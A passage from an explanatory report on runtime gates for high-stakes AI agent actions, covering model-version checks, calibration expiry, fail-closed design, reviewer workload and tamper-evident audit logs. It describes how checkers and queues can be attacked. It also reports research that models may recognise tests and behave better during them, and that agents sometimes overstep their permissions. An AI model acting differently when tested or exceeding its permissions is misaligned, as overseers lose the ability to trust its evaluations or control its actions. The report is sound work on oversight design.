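| Calibration | The company should re-evaluate the receipt but may still accept it | Recalibrating the fact-checker |
| Evidence | The company must not rely on the receipt | Fetching the evidence again |

Krausz separates the dates because a single date would put everything on the shortest schedule. The draft's example receipt is valid for 24 hours, and recalibrating a fact-checker every day would be wasteful.

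The softer rule for calibration is hard to defend for high-stakes actions. The gate's confidence threshold means little if nobody knows whether the fact-checker's confidence is still accurate. Krausz recommends that companies log and flag stale calibration, but this doesn't stop a payment from going through. Because the draft lets each company set its own policy, a company with a mandatory calibration check can treat stale calibration as a failure. It should also reject receipts without a calibration date.

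The acting model's approval needs an expiry date too. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling high-impact AI, requires independent approvers to sign a manifest that covers the model, its prompt, its tools and its routing. When the manifest expires or any of these changes materially, the model goes offline until the approvers re-evaluate it and sign again. Eslamimehr verified this rule in an eight-state formal model, not in a working system.

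Neither proposal specifies how long a calibration record should stay valid. A company could base the period on how quickly its cases change. A record for paying rent to the same landlord might reasonably last a year, while one for spotting fraudulent invoices might last a month.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss within a limit. Suppose a company lets payments above some confidence level skip a manager's review, and wants at most 1% of all payments to be both wrong and unreviewed. It would go through four steps:

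1. Collect *n* past decisions by the model whose outcomes are known.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong payments that would have skipped review. Call this number *k*.
3. Add one to the count, in case the next payment is also wrong, and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is within the limit, α (alpha).

The condition is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 499 past decisions, the results might look like this:

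| Confidence needed to skip review | Payments that skip review | Wrong among them | (*k* + 1) / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 430 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 350 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 180 | 1 | 0.4% |

The company would choose 95%. The method sets the threshold from the outcomes, so the model's confidence doesn't need to be calibrated. But the limit applies to errors as a share of all payments, not of those that skip review. Of the 350 payments that skipped review, 4 were wrong, or 1.1%.

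The method also needs at least 99 past decisions for a limit of 1%, even if no payment was wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) fell below the same minimum with a related method, because one of its tests had only 82 calibration cases. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 decisions without an error. That is fewer than the 3,000 required by the rule of three, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible sets of past decisions, not with 95% confidence for the company's particular set.

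The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case resembles the calibration cases. If the new payment were shuffled in with the 499 old ones, each of the 500 should be equally likely to be the new one. An attacker who designs an invoice after studying the old cases breaks this assumption, and so does a company that starts paying suppliers in a new country. A new model can also break it, even if the payment is ordinary, because model B's confidence score may follow a different pattern from the 499 scores model A produced.

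Eslamimehr therefore treats the guarantee as suspended when conditions shift, and warns that evidence doesn't automatically carry over to a new version, prompt, set of tools or routing. SAGE also includes an allowance for shifts that a company expects. It assumes that a share ε (epsilon) of the probability falls on the worst possible outcome:

Risk = (1 − ε) × estimated loss + ε × worst loss

Suppose the estimated chance of a wrong payment is 1%, a wrong payment counts as a loss of 1, and the company sets ε at 5%:

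0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06

A gate with a 2% limit would now refuse the payment. This sensibly makes the gate stricter when the company is less sure of its evidence, but someone still has to choose ε, and there is no good reason to choose 5% over 50% for a model version that nobody has tested.

### The same model under different conditions

Changing a model's settings can break the assumption even if its weights stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers. The set should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, here 90%. A gate could allow an action only when the set contains a single answer.

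The researchers kept the questions and the eight small trained models the same, but varied the models' numerical precision and temperature, a setting that concentrates or spreads out a model's probabilities. In one comparison, the models ran with 4-bit weights at a low temperature. If the researchers had calibrated the method under those settings, its answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. If they had calibrated it under other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

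The effect varied widely, and in some cases a mismatch made the sets right more often than intended, so a company can't apply one standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a cautious alternative, calibrating under every setting the provider might use and adopting the strictest threshold. This would send more payments to a manager and wouldn't protect against a setting nobody thought to include.

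Calibration can also get worse during a single task. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the stated confidence of three models over five-turn conversations and found that calibration error grew significantly in two of them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes a similar problem in long conversations, where a model loses track of earlier information but still sounds confident. If a company builds its record of an agent's calibration from single invoices, it shouldn't rely on that record when the agent has just read 40 e-mails about a disputed invoice.

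### Whether calibration carries over to a new version

Few studies have tested whether a model's stated confidence stays calibrated from one version to the next, and none of those discussed here involved payments or medication. The study by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, described earlier, is a reason for caution.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source. The newer generation's answers were more consistent with its stated confidence. New prompts improved calibration for every model, which means that a company can change its agent's calibration just by rewriting the prompt.

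More studies have examined the scores that models give to other people's work. These scores aren't statements of confidence, but confidence could also shift between model versions, which would affect a gate that compares it with a fixed threshold. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new versions differed from the old ones in three ways, each of which calls for a different response.

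| Model | What changed | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores became more lenient overall | Adjust the scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher, which changed the ranking | Score everything again or keep the old version |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new version |

Adjusting the scale removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed, for both Qwen and Gemma. In another test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the threshold. Recalibrating reduced this to 19%, which would still be far too high for a gate that controls large payments.

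*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found an even larger difference between two versions of Claude Opus that reviewed the same 24 papers. The researchers told both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers acceptable, and Opus 5.5 rated 12% acceptable. The gap never fell below 43 percentage points when the researchers changed the instructions or the software around the models.

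Newer versions aren't always better. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases with human survey results, and the newest matched them worst. The test used only 14 pairs of questions, so the ranking is uncertain.

Recalibrating can restore a guarantee on average while changing many individual decisions. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) tested image classifiers after adding new labels. Recalibration restored the promised accuracy of the classifiers' sets of predicted labels, but it changed at least one decision about an old label on 53% to 90% of new images. A company that recalibrates after adding a category of payment should therefore check whether its decisions on the old categories have changed. Calibrating each label separately avoided the problem, because adding one label then didn't affect the others.

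### A model that recognises a test

Version checks and expiry dates are useful only if the original test measured the model's normal behaviour. Researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they appear to recognise a test. Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, and much less is known about whether recognising a test also affects how accurately a model states its confidence.

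A payment agent could probably recognise a crude simulation from its round amounts and invented suppliers. If it then took more care than it does with real payments, its calibration record would overstate its real calibration from the start, and an unchanged version number would give false reassurance.

A company can reduce this risk by testing the agent on real past invoices and comparing the results with the agent's supervised work on live ones. Suppose the agent gets 97% of the test payments right but only 90% of the live ones. It may have recognised the test, or the test may have been too easy. In either case, the company should use the lower figure.

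### Full re-testing or limits agreed in advance

The strictest response to an update is to repeat the whole calibration, which *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends for gates whose thresholds depend on a model's scores. After any update to the scoring model, the company freezes the new version, collects and scores a fresh set of cases, and recalculates the threshold before using it.

The best argument for full re-testing is that nobody can reliably predict which cases a new version will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would identify them. One signal worked fairly well on a coding test for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but much less well on the same test for the next update. A company that re-tests only the cases it expects to change may therefore miss new errors in the others.

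Full re-testing takes time, however. Measuring accuracy to within two percentage points requires about 460 decisions, or nearly a year at ten high-stakes payments a week. The provider could release several more versions in that time, while the company would be stuck with an older model even if the update fixed a serious fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can agree on certain changes in advance and make them later without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), of which the agency published a new edition in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

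- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

If a change misses its targets, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan.

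*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. For the second version, Fibresolve's maker, which employs several of the researchers, added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Their plan allowed the new version to be at most 10 percentage points worse at detecting the disease or at ruling it out.

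| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed because even the lower ends of the intervals were well above −10. The maker kept the first version as a fallback for patients whose lung capacity was unknown. The limits did not cover calibration, so a payment gate that relied on confidence would need an additional limit for it.

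A change control plan still requires testing, but it removes the need for a new approval when the results stay within agreed limits. Supporters can argue that this brings improvements into use sooner and prevents a company from lowering its standards after a disappointing result. Critics can reply that the limits may be too loose. A payment company would be unlikely to accept a model that was 10 points worse, and a model could stay within limits on overall results despite a much larger decline in one risk class.

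Testing both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a company runs versions A and B on 1,000 archived payments, and they differ on 30. B is right on 18 of these and A on 12, so B is 0.6 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +1.7. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 payments, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide. Using the same cases helps less with calibration, because the company has to compare B's confidence with the outcomes, not with A's answers.

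The company should also compare each update with the version it originally approved. If it compared each update only with the previous version, three updates that each lost nine points could all pass a 10-point limit, and the model would end up 27 points worse.

A company that rents its model can't fully copy the FDA's approach. The FDA expects a manufacturer to describe specific changes in advance, but a customer rarely knows what the provider will change next. The company can still agree on the results a new snapshot must achieve, including a limit on the calibration error in each risk class. Until B meets them, the company can stay with A, but only while the provider offers it. The company should therefore start testing B as soon as the provider releases it, without waiting for the alias to move.

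## What should happen when a check fails?

When a gate blocks an action, the company still has to pay the supplier or treat the patient. What it should do next depends on why the check failed. A mismatch means the wrong model or configuration is running. Inadequate evidence means the model is the right one, but its calibration record is poor, out of date or missing. An unavailable checker means nobody knows yet whether the model would pass.

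All three block the payment in the running example, but only the last is likely to resolve itself:

| Event | Example on Wednesday | Does trying again help? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The company approved A, but the alias leads to B | No, the alias will lead to B again | Call A by its fixed identifier, or have a person take over |
| Inadequate evidence | The company has approved B but has no record of its payment decisions | No, building a record takes months | Use a model that has a record, or have a person take over |
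| Unavailable checker | The service that confirms the snapshot doesn't respond | Often | Retry briefly, then hold the payment |

Passoja draws part of this distinction in Accountability-Gated Deployment. A changed configuration always leads to a refusal, but if the service that reports revoked credentials is down, the response depends on the type of action.

A mismatch also needs an investigation, because the cause could be a routine update or an attack. If the provider has moved an alias, every payment that day will fail the check for the same reason, so the company should fix the cause once instead of asking a manager about each payment.

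### Retry, switch, ask, wait or stop

Under the Runtime Assurance Contract, the agent can respond to a failure by retrying the step, switching to another component, escalating to a person, deferring the action while holding a safe state, or stopping. Zabolotnii specifies which responses suit each gate. For the context and evidence gates, the table gives the responses from Zabolotnii's examples.

| Failed gate | Next step |
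|---|---|
| Bounds | Escalate, defer or stop |
| Context | Retry, for example by fetching an out-of-date medication list again |
| Evidence | Verify the missing information, and escalate if the consequences are serious |
| Eligibility | Switch or stop |
| Supervision | Defer or stop |
| Resolution | Retry, escalate or stop |

Both checks on the model belong to the eligibility gate, so the listed responses are to switch models or stop. Asking a manager to approve the payment isn't listed, which makes sense because a manager can judge whether the company owes the money but can't tell from the payment which snapshot prepared it. The manager can still make the payment personally, in which case the model no longer acts. More generally, escalating a failure doesn't clear it under the contract. A qualified reviewer has to resolve it or take over under a recorded policy.

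Each proposed action has a retry budget. A retry or a switch after a recoverable failure uses up one unit, and once the budget is zero, the agent can only escalate, defer or stop. The limit matters because some checks give different answers on different tries. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly passes a forged invoice 5% of the time, independently on each try. With three tries, the chance that it passes at least once is

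1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With 20 tries, it is 64%. The company also has to stop the agent from getting a new budget by resubmitting the same payment as a new request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a limit like this that is already in use. An automated classifier reviews the coding agent's commands, and when it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user to approve each command.

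Retrying is safest when the checker is down, provided the software repeats only the check and not the payment. In the system Shaw tested, the client retries at most twice, and only if it received an error or never reached the decision point. Each retry uses the same identifier, so if the decision point has already recorded a decision, it returns that one instead of making another. Short waits were often enough because service usually returned within about a second of the fault ending, and always within five seconds.

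Under the contract, a replacement model has to pass the identity and calibration checks itself, even if it is an older model that the company once approved. In the running example, the company may have withdrawn A's approval because of a security flaw, or A's calibration record may have expired or be too small for large transfers. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by going back to old code without checking what it would do.

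### The case for failing closed

For a large payment, waiting is usually much cheaper than making a mistake. Suppose the company owes interest of 8% a year on late payments. Paying 2 million euros a day late costs about 440 euros:

2,000,000 × 0.08 / 365 ≈ 438

If a company can't recover any of a wrong payment, waiting a day for the checker is worthwhile whenever the unchecked payment has more than about a 1 in 4,600 chance of being wrong. Few companies could show that their agent is that reliable without the check.

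Failing closed also removes an incentive to attack the checker. If a gate let actions through whenever it couldn't reach the service that lists revoked certificates, someone with a stolen certificate could get an action through just by cutting the connection. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore refuses a request when that service is unreachable, when it can't read the current state of the target system, or when its evidence is incomplete.

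An attacker may be able to make a check fail simply by sending too many requests. A single worker in Shaw's system accepts 64 requests at once and answers the next one with the same error it gives in an outage. Delay can also make the check fail. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the decision point and its database, 88% of the requests from a fail-closed role went without a decision during the fault. A fail-open rule would have let all of those actions go ahead unchecked.

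Companies should check whether a gate fails open or closed before they rely on it. The product that Shaw tested fails open by default, even for roles meant to enforce the policy. When Shaw set one role to fail closed and shut down parts of the system, the client refused 364 of the role's 6,163 calls and ran none without a recorded approval. A second role, which only observed and failed open, ran all 5,647 of its calls, including 103 with no recorded decision.

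### When stopping does harm

Failing closed is safe only if stopping is safe. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road.

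*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars also blocked fire crews called to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself.

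The cars were waiting for a person to check the situation, but waiting for a check of the model would work the same way. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power outages. Waymo has since given the cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

Google drew a similar conclusion from an outage in June 2025. An incident report quoted by Willison (2025) traces errors across Google Cloud to a new policy check on usage quotas that lacked proper error handling. According to the copy of the report published by Ventrata, Google plans to make the service that runs these checks fail open. That is reasonable for quotas, because letting a customer use too much for an hour does little harm, but it isn't a good precedent for large payments.

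Medicine is harder because blocking an action and allowing it can both do serious harm. Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can delay care, deny service and favour patients with better access to scarce reviewers. Suppose an agent has prepared an order for an urgent antibiotic and the calibration service is down. The gate can block the agent without blocking the treatment if a clinician can place the order by a route that doesn't depend on the gate. The contract requires someone to be responsible for that fallback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that naming a person in an escalation table doesn't keep that person's skills current, so staff also need to practise using the fallback.

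Some robots can't wait for a clinician or an operator. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer that fails closed by default, and acknowledges that failing closed could cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes approving a small set of emergency actions in advance, each under its own narrow conditions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position or asking for help. Everything else still fails closed, and the robot must not fall back on the language model's raw command if the gate crashes.

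### Different rules for different actions

Passoja would set the response to an outage by class of action:

| Class of action | Response |
|---|---|
| Financial, identity-related or irreversible | Block it |
| Physical movement | Disable the movement but keep monitoring |
| Minor and reversible | Use a stored approval until it expires, then check again |

For machines, Passoja adds that refusing permission must reliably disable high-energy movement without causing an uncontrolled shutdown. A robot arm might slowly lower its load, then cut power to its motors but keep its cameras and radio on. This is hard to specify, as the San Francisco cars show, because switching off a car's motor is safe in a parking space but not in front of a fire station. The policy therefore has to define the safe state for each situation.

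The financial class is also rather broad, since it would block a 40-euro refund during an outage as well as a transfer of 2 million euros. A company could reasonably move small, recallable refunds into the third class and cap them. If the agent could issue at most 50 refunds of 40 euros on stored approvals, the company could lose at most 2,000 euros in one outage.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, lets staff view old data labelled with its age during an outage, but rejects, suspends or holds high-risk requests if it can't confirm critical evidence. When service returns, components have to verify their material again instead of treating the stored copy as current.

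### Temporary permissions for an outage

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, October 2026) proposes a more detailed way to keep minor actions going. In its AAM/5C model, a reference design for large companies' IT systems, a central service normally authorizes every action. Because a failure of that service would stop even harmless actions, the service can also issue a "capability envelope" in advance. This is a signed permission that local software can check on its own.

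Suppose an agent sends payment reminders. An envelope might let it send up to 200 reminders to existing customers in the next 15 minutes. The envelope has five properties:

- It lists the permitted types of action, the resources and the quotas.
- It expires soon.
- The local enforcement point can check it without contacting the central service.
- The company can revoke it at any time.
- Auditors can review each action afterwards.

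Local software can check an envelope but never create, renew or extend one, because an attacker who took over the local machine during an outage could otherwise issue any permission. The enforcement point also refuses to act if its list of revoked permissions is too old. The list must therefore be more reliably available than the central service, or it becomes the new single point of failure. The design also depends on keeping the signing keys safe, which it leaves to the company.

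Envelopes cover only actions of low or moderate importance. Goujon gives financial effects as an example of high importance, so payments would still need approval from the central service. Irreversible actions would also need a person's approval. If the central service is down, payments and irreversible actions have to wait. Goujon accepts this delay because the company might not be able to withdraw a permission that had become dangerous during an outage.

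The local checks cover the envelope's signature, version, scope and expiry, and whether anyone has quarantined the agent. They don't compare the running model with the approved one. If a provider moved an alias during the outage, B could use an envelope issued for A. A company could prevent this by including the configuration fingerprint in the envelope and having the enforcement point compare it with the running configuration.

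Goujon also requires a company that goes back to an earlier policy to reissue it under a new version number, so that permissions granted under the old number don't become valid again. The same rule would suit a company that returns to an older model. The AAM/5C model is conceptual, and Goujon reports no tests of it.

### Whether people can handle the refusals

A gate that refers every doubtful case to a person needs enough people. The conjunction that Zabolotnii tested wrongly refused two of 87 legitimate changes. As an illustration, suppose a company's gate made mistakes at that rate on 1,000 legitimate actions a day:

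1,000 × 2 / 87 ≈ 23

At 20 minutes each, 23 reviews take nearly eight hours. The real figure could be very different, because the 87 cases were constructed coding cases rather than real payments. Even if they had been a random sample, they would be consistent with anything from about 6 to 80 false refusals a day.

One full-time reviewer is not enough for this workload, although 24 reviews would fit into an eight-hour day. If requests arrive at random and the time each takes varies a lot, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to answer:

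1 / (24 − 23) = 1 working day

With a second reviewer, the average falls to about 26 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends converting every escalation rate into an expected number of cases before adopting it, because a rate that sounds small, such as 2.3%, can still require a lot of staff time.

Failures are worse when they happen together. If the checker is down for one hour of an eight-hour day, 125 actions fail the check, and reviewing them all would take about 42 hours. San Francisco's stranded cars had the same problem. It is usually better to defer the actions until the checker is back and have people review only the few that can't wait.

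Nobody appears to have published the refusal rate or the cost of reviews for a deployed gate that checks a model's identity and calibration. The nearest figures come from coding agents. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions. At that rate, a gate would wrongly block four of the 1,000 actions, which would take 80 minutes to review. The classifier also missed 17% of a set of real actions in which the agent had gone too far, so a low rate of false refusals doesn't mean a gate is good.

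### Reviewers who stop looking

Having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee good reviews. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

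The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so other reviewers might do better. But the decline over a session should concern any company that sends dozens of cases a day to the same manager. It also makes a return to manual approval after repeated blocks less reassuring. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

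Reviewers can also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. Their comments suggested that they were scrutinising the code less, not only learning to trust a good agent. Its recommendations include rotating reviewers and having someone inspect long runs of approvals.

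If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled this, without studying real reviewers, and found that safety was highest when the gate escalated only some cases. In a separate test in the same paper, people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so two careful managers may disagree about the same blocked payment.

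Whether an agent is worth using at all can depend on how accurate its human reviewers are assumed to be. *READY or Not* (2026) compared 496 policies for dividing cases between an agent and people. When the researchers assumed that people got 80% of their cases right instead of 90%, the policies had to be stricter about what the agent could handle alone. The average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points to 76%, and 311 policies sent them every case.

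*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and measuring how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The payment company might delay routine refunds so that a manager can review the 2-million-euro transfer properly.

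### Late reviews and deliberate failures

Under the contract, silence never counts as approval, even when the queue is long. Otherwise, a criminal could get a forged invoice paid by flooding the queue. If one reviewer can handle 24 requests a day, the criminal could submit 100 harmless but doubtful requests before the invoice, so that it reached its deadline unread. A late approval shouldn't release a payment either. If the manager answers on Thursday, the payment needs a new review request, because the bank details or the model may have changed since Wednesday.

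This protects the money, but the criminal can still delay everyone else's payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the number of escalations as something to control. Too many escalations either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing is probably better, because a second approver doubles the work when reviewers have the least time.

An attacker can also stop the service by making the checks fail. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a design that halts every agent in the affected area if the attestation service is unreachable for longer than a set period. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can keep the network disrupted, for example by jamming it, can keep those agents halted. They recommend several independent routes to the attestation service and a backup in another region.

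A backup checker must meet the same standard as the main one. If the backup approved payments without a calibration record, an attacker could disable the main checker to get the weaker check. A company should also limit how many requests each agent can send, so that one compromised agent can't use up the checker's capacity. The company can then fail closed for large payments without letting a single agent stop them all.

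## What should the record say about replaced model versions?

Suppose an auditor asks which model decided to send a payment eight months ago. The log's "model" column contains only the alias that the company's code used. To answer, the company would have to find out which snapshot the alias pointed to then.

The tianpan.co blog post *The Compliance Audit That Asked Which Model Produced Which Output* describes an illustrative company whose log attributes every decision to "v1". That name is an alias, and the model behind it changed four times during the audit period, through an upgrade, a new round of fine-tuning (extra training), a vendor's capacity change and a six-hour rollback. The company can't tell from its current settings which model made a past decision, because they determine only which model it will call next. It could match the time of each decision with a history of the alias,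 but only if someone recorded every change, including the six-hour rollback.

tianpan.co recommends saving the model's identifier in the same operation that saves the decision. The log needs one column for the model the company requested and another for the model named in the provider's response.

### What each decision's record should contain

The model's name is only part of what an auditor needs. An adequate record would cover the following:

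| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The model requested and the model named in the response | Which model decided? |
| Configuration | The fingerprint, with a stored copy of the instructions, tools and settings behind it | Was the model set up as approved? |
| Calibration evidence | The version of the calibration record, its risk class, number of cases and expiry date | What did the company know about the model's confidence? |
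| Rule in force | The policy's version and hash | Which requirements applied? |
| Checks | Each result (pass, fail or unknown), its time and the reason for any failure | Why did the gate allow or refuse the action? |
| Approver | The person, the time and the exact request | Who approved it? |
| Action | The tool, amount, recipient and bank reference | What happened? |
| Outcome | Whether the decision proved right, and how the company found out | Was the model right? |

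The company has to store the configuration itself because nobody can recover it from a hash. With only the hash, an auditor could confirm that two payments used the same configuration, but could not tell what the instructions were.

The receipts in Passoja's design cover part of this list. Each one contains the time, the identifiers of the agent, gate, credential and tool, hashes of the inputs and arguments, and a summary of the rules applied. They don't record the model, calibration evidence or the outcome. To identify the model, an auditor would have to look up the credential, which contains the configuration hash, so the company must keep old credentials for as long as it keeps the receipts.

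### The entries for the 2-million-euro payment

In the running example, the alias moved from snapshot A to snapshot B on Tuesday night, between the manager's approval and the payment. Suppose the company responded on Wednesday by calling A under its fixed identifier. Its policy for large transfers, version 7, requires the 95% interval for a model's accuracy to stay within five percentage points of its stated confidence. The record would look like this:

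| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 10:00 | Approval | The manager approves 2 million euros to the supplier's account; snapshot A, configuration 12, policy 7 |
| 2 | Wednesday, 09:00 | Refusal | Requested the alias, received B; identity fails; calibration fails because B has no record; Monday's approval has lapsed; no money sent |
| 3 | Wednesday, 09:30 | Alias change | The provider moved the alias from A to B on Tuesday night as a routine update; the company still approves only A |
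| 4 | Wednesday, 10:00 | Approval | The manager approves the payment again, for A under its fixed identifier |
| 5 | Wednesday, 10:05 | Payment | Requested A, received A; configuration 12, policy 7; calibration record A-1 (190 right of 200); all checks pass; bank reference |
| 6 | Two weeks later | Outcome | The supplier confirms receipt, and the invoice matches the delivery; decision right |
| 7 | Five months later | Replacement | B replaces A for large transfers because the provider will retire A; calibration record B-1; approved by the head of payments |

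Eight months later, the auditor finds the answer, A, in entry 5. A company that had kept only its alias's history would have answered B, because the alias had pointed to B since Tuesday night.

The refusal should have its own entry even though no money moved. Without it, the auditor would find two approvals for one payment and might suspect a duplicate. Passoja's gate likewise writes a signed receipt with a reason code for each refusal. These receipts can also help investigators spot an attack.

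Entry 3 records both when the alias moved and when the company found out. Other agents may have used B overnight through a route without an identity check, and the two times tell the company which decisions to review.

Entry 7 adds the replacement to the record, linking A to B and giving the reason. If the company instead kept a single field for its approved model and changed it from A to B, Wednesday's payment would appear to come from an unapproved model. The company would also lose the evidence that A was ever approved.

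The same rule should apply to the calibration record. Suppose that in the sixth month, the company discovers that five of A's 200 earlier decisions paid forged invoices. This lowers A's total to 185 correct decisions, or 92.5%, with an interval for its accuracy of about 88% to 95%. A would fail under policy 7. The company should save this as record A-2 and leave entry 5 linked to A-1, because the gate could use only what the company knew on Wednesday. The link to A-1 also helps the company find every other payment that relied on the mistaken figure.

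### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it. In a hash chain, each receipt includes the hash of the one before it:

*hₙ* = H(receipt *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 2 from a refusal to a pass, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3.

A forger could recompute all the later hashes in almost no time. Signatures make this harder because the forger also needs the signing key, but a company that wants to rewrite its own log has the key. The chain therefore protects outsiders only if one of them holds a recent hash. If the company sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect any later change to earlier entries. The auditor can also detect whether the company has deleted its most recent entries, which the chain alone wouldn't reveal. The auditor learns nothing about the payments from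 the hash.

A chain can't correct an entry that was false when it was written. If the provider runs B but names A in its response, the gate writes "A" in the receipt, and the chain preserves the error. When the company discovers a false entry, it should leave that entry in place and add a correction that points to it.

A chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, either. An engineer with the bank password could make a payment without going through the gate, and every hash in the log would still match.

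### Checking an old decision under old rules

Like models, policies change. Suppose that in the third month the company issues policy 8, which reduces the permitted gap from five percentage points to two. A's 200 decisions would no longer be enough, so the gate would refuse Wednesday's payment if it came up again. An auditor needs policy 7 to judge the original decision fairly.

Krausz's draft, in which a fact-checker signs receipts for claims, would let an auditor repeat an old decision. Publishers may never change the rules in a document after releasing it, so the auditor can fetch the old document, check it against the hash in the receipt and apply the same rules. A gate that expects a newer version has to reject the old receipt, so nobody can use it to get around newer rules.

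An auditor should check whether the receipt was valid at the time of the decision, rather than compare its expiry date with the current time as the draft's procedure does. The example receipt lasts only 24 hours, so under the draft's procedure every such receipt would produce a "halt" eight months later. The company should also keep its own copies of the rule documents, since a hash is no use if the document has disappeared from the publisher's website. Krausz's draft expires on 14 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

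Being able to reconstruct the old rules doesn't show that they were good. If policy 7 was too lenient, the record will still show that the gate applied it correctly.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, go further and define when the record of an agent's whole task counts as valid. The record has three parts: a contract (C), which sets out what the agent may do and for how long; the sequence of events (T); and a replay context (R). The replay context includes a hash of the model, the versions of the policy and tools, and the outside information the agent received. The record is valid if it is well formed (WF) and meets five conditions:

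PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

- **I₁:** A valid authorization was in force when the task began.
- **I₂:** The gate allowed every action that had an effect, and each action stayed within its permission.
- **I₃:** Nothing took effect after a refusal on the same branch of the task.
- **I₄:** The signatures, the order of events and the hash chain are intact.
- **I₅ₐ:** The versions, settings and inputs in the replay context match the hash stored with each event.

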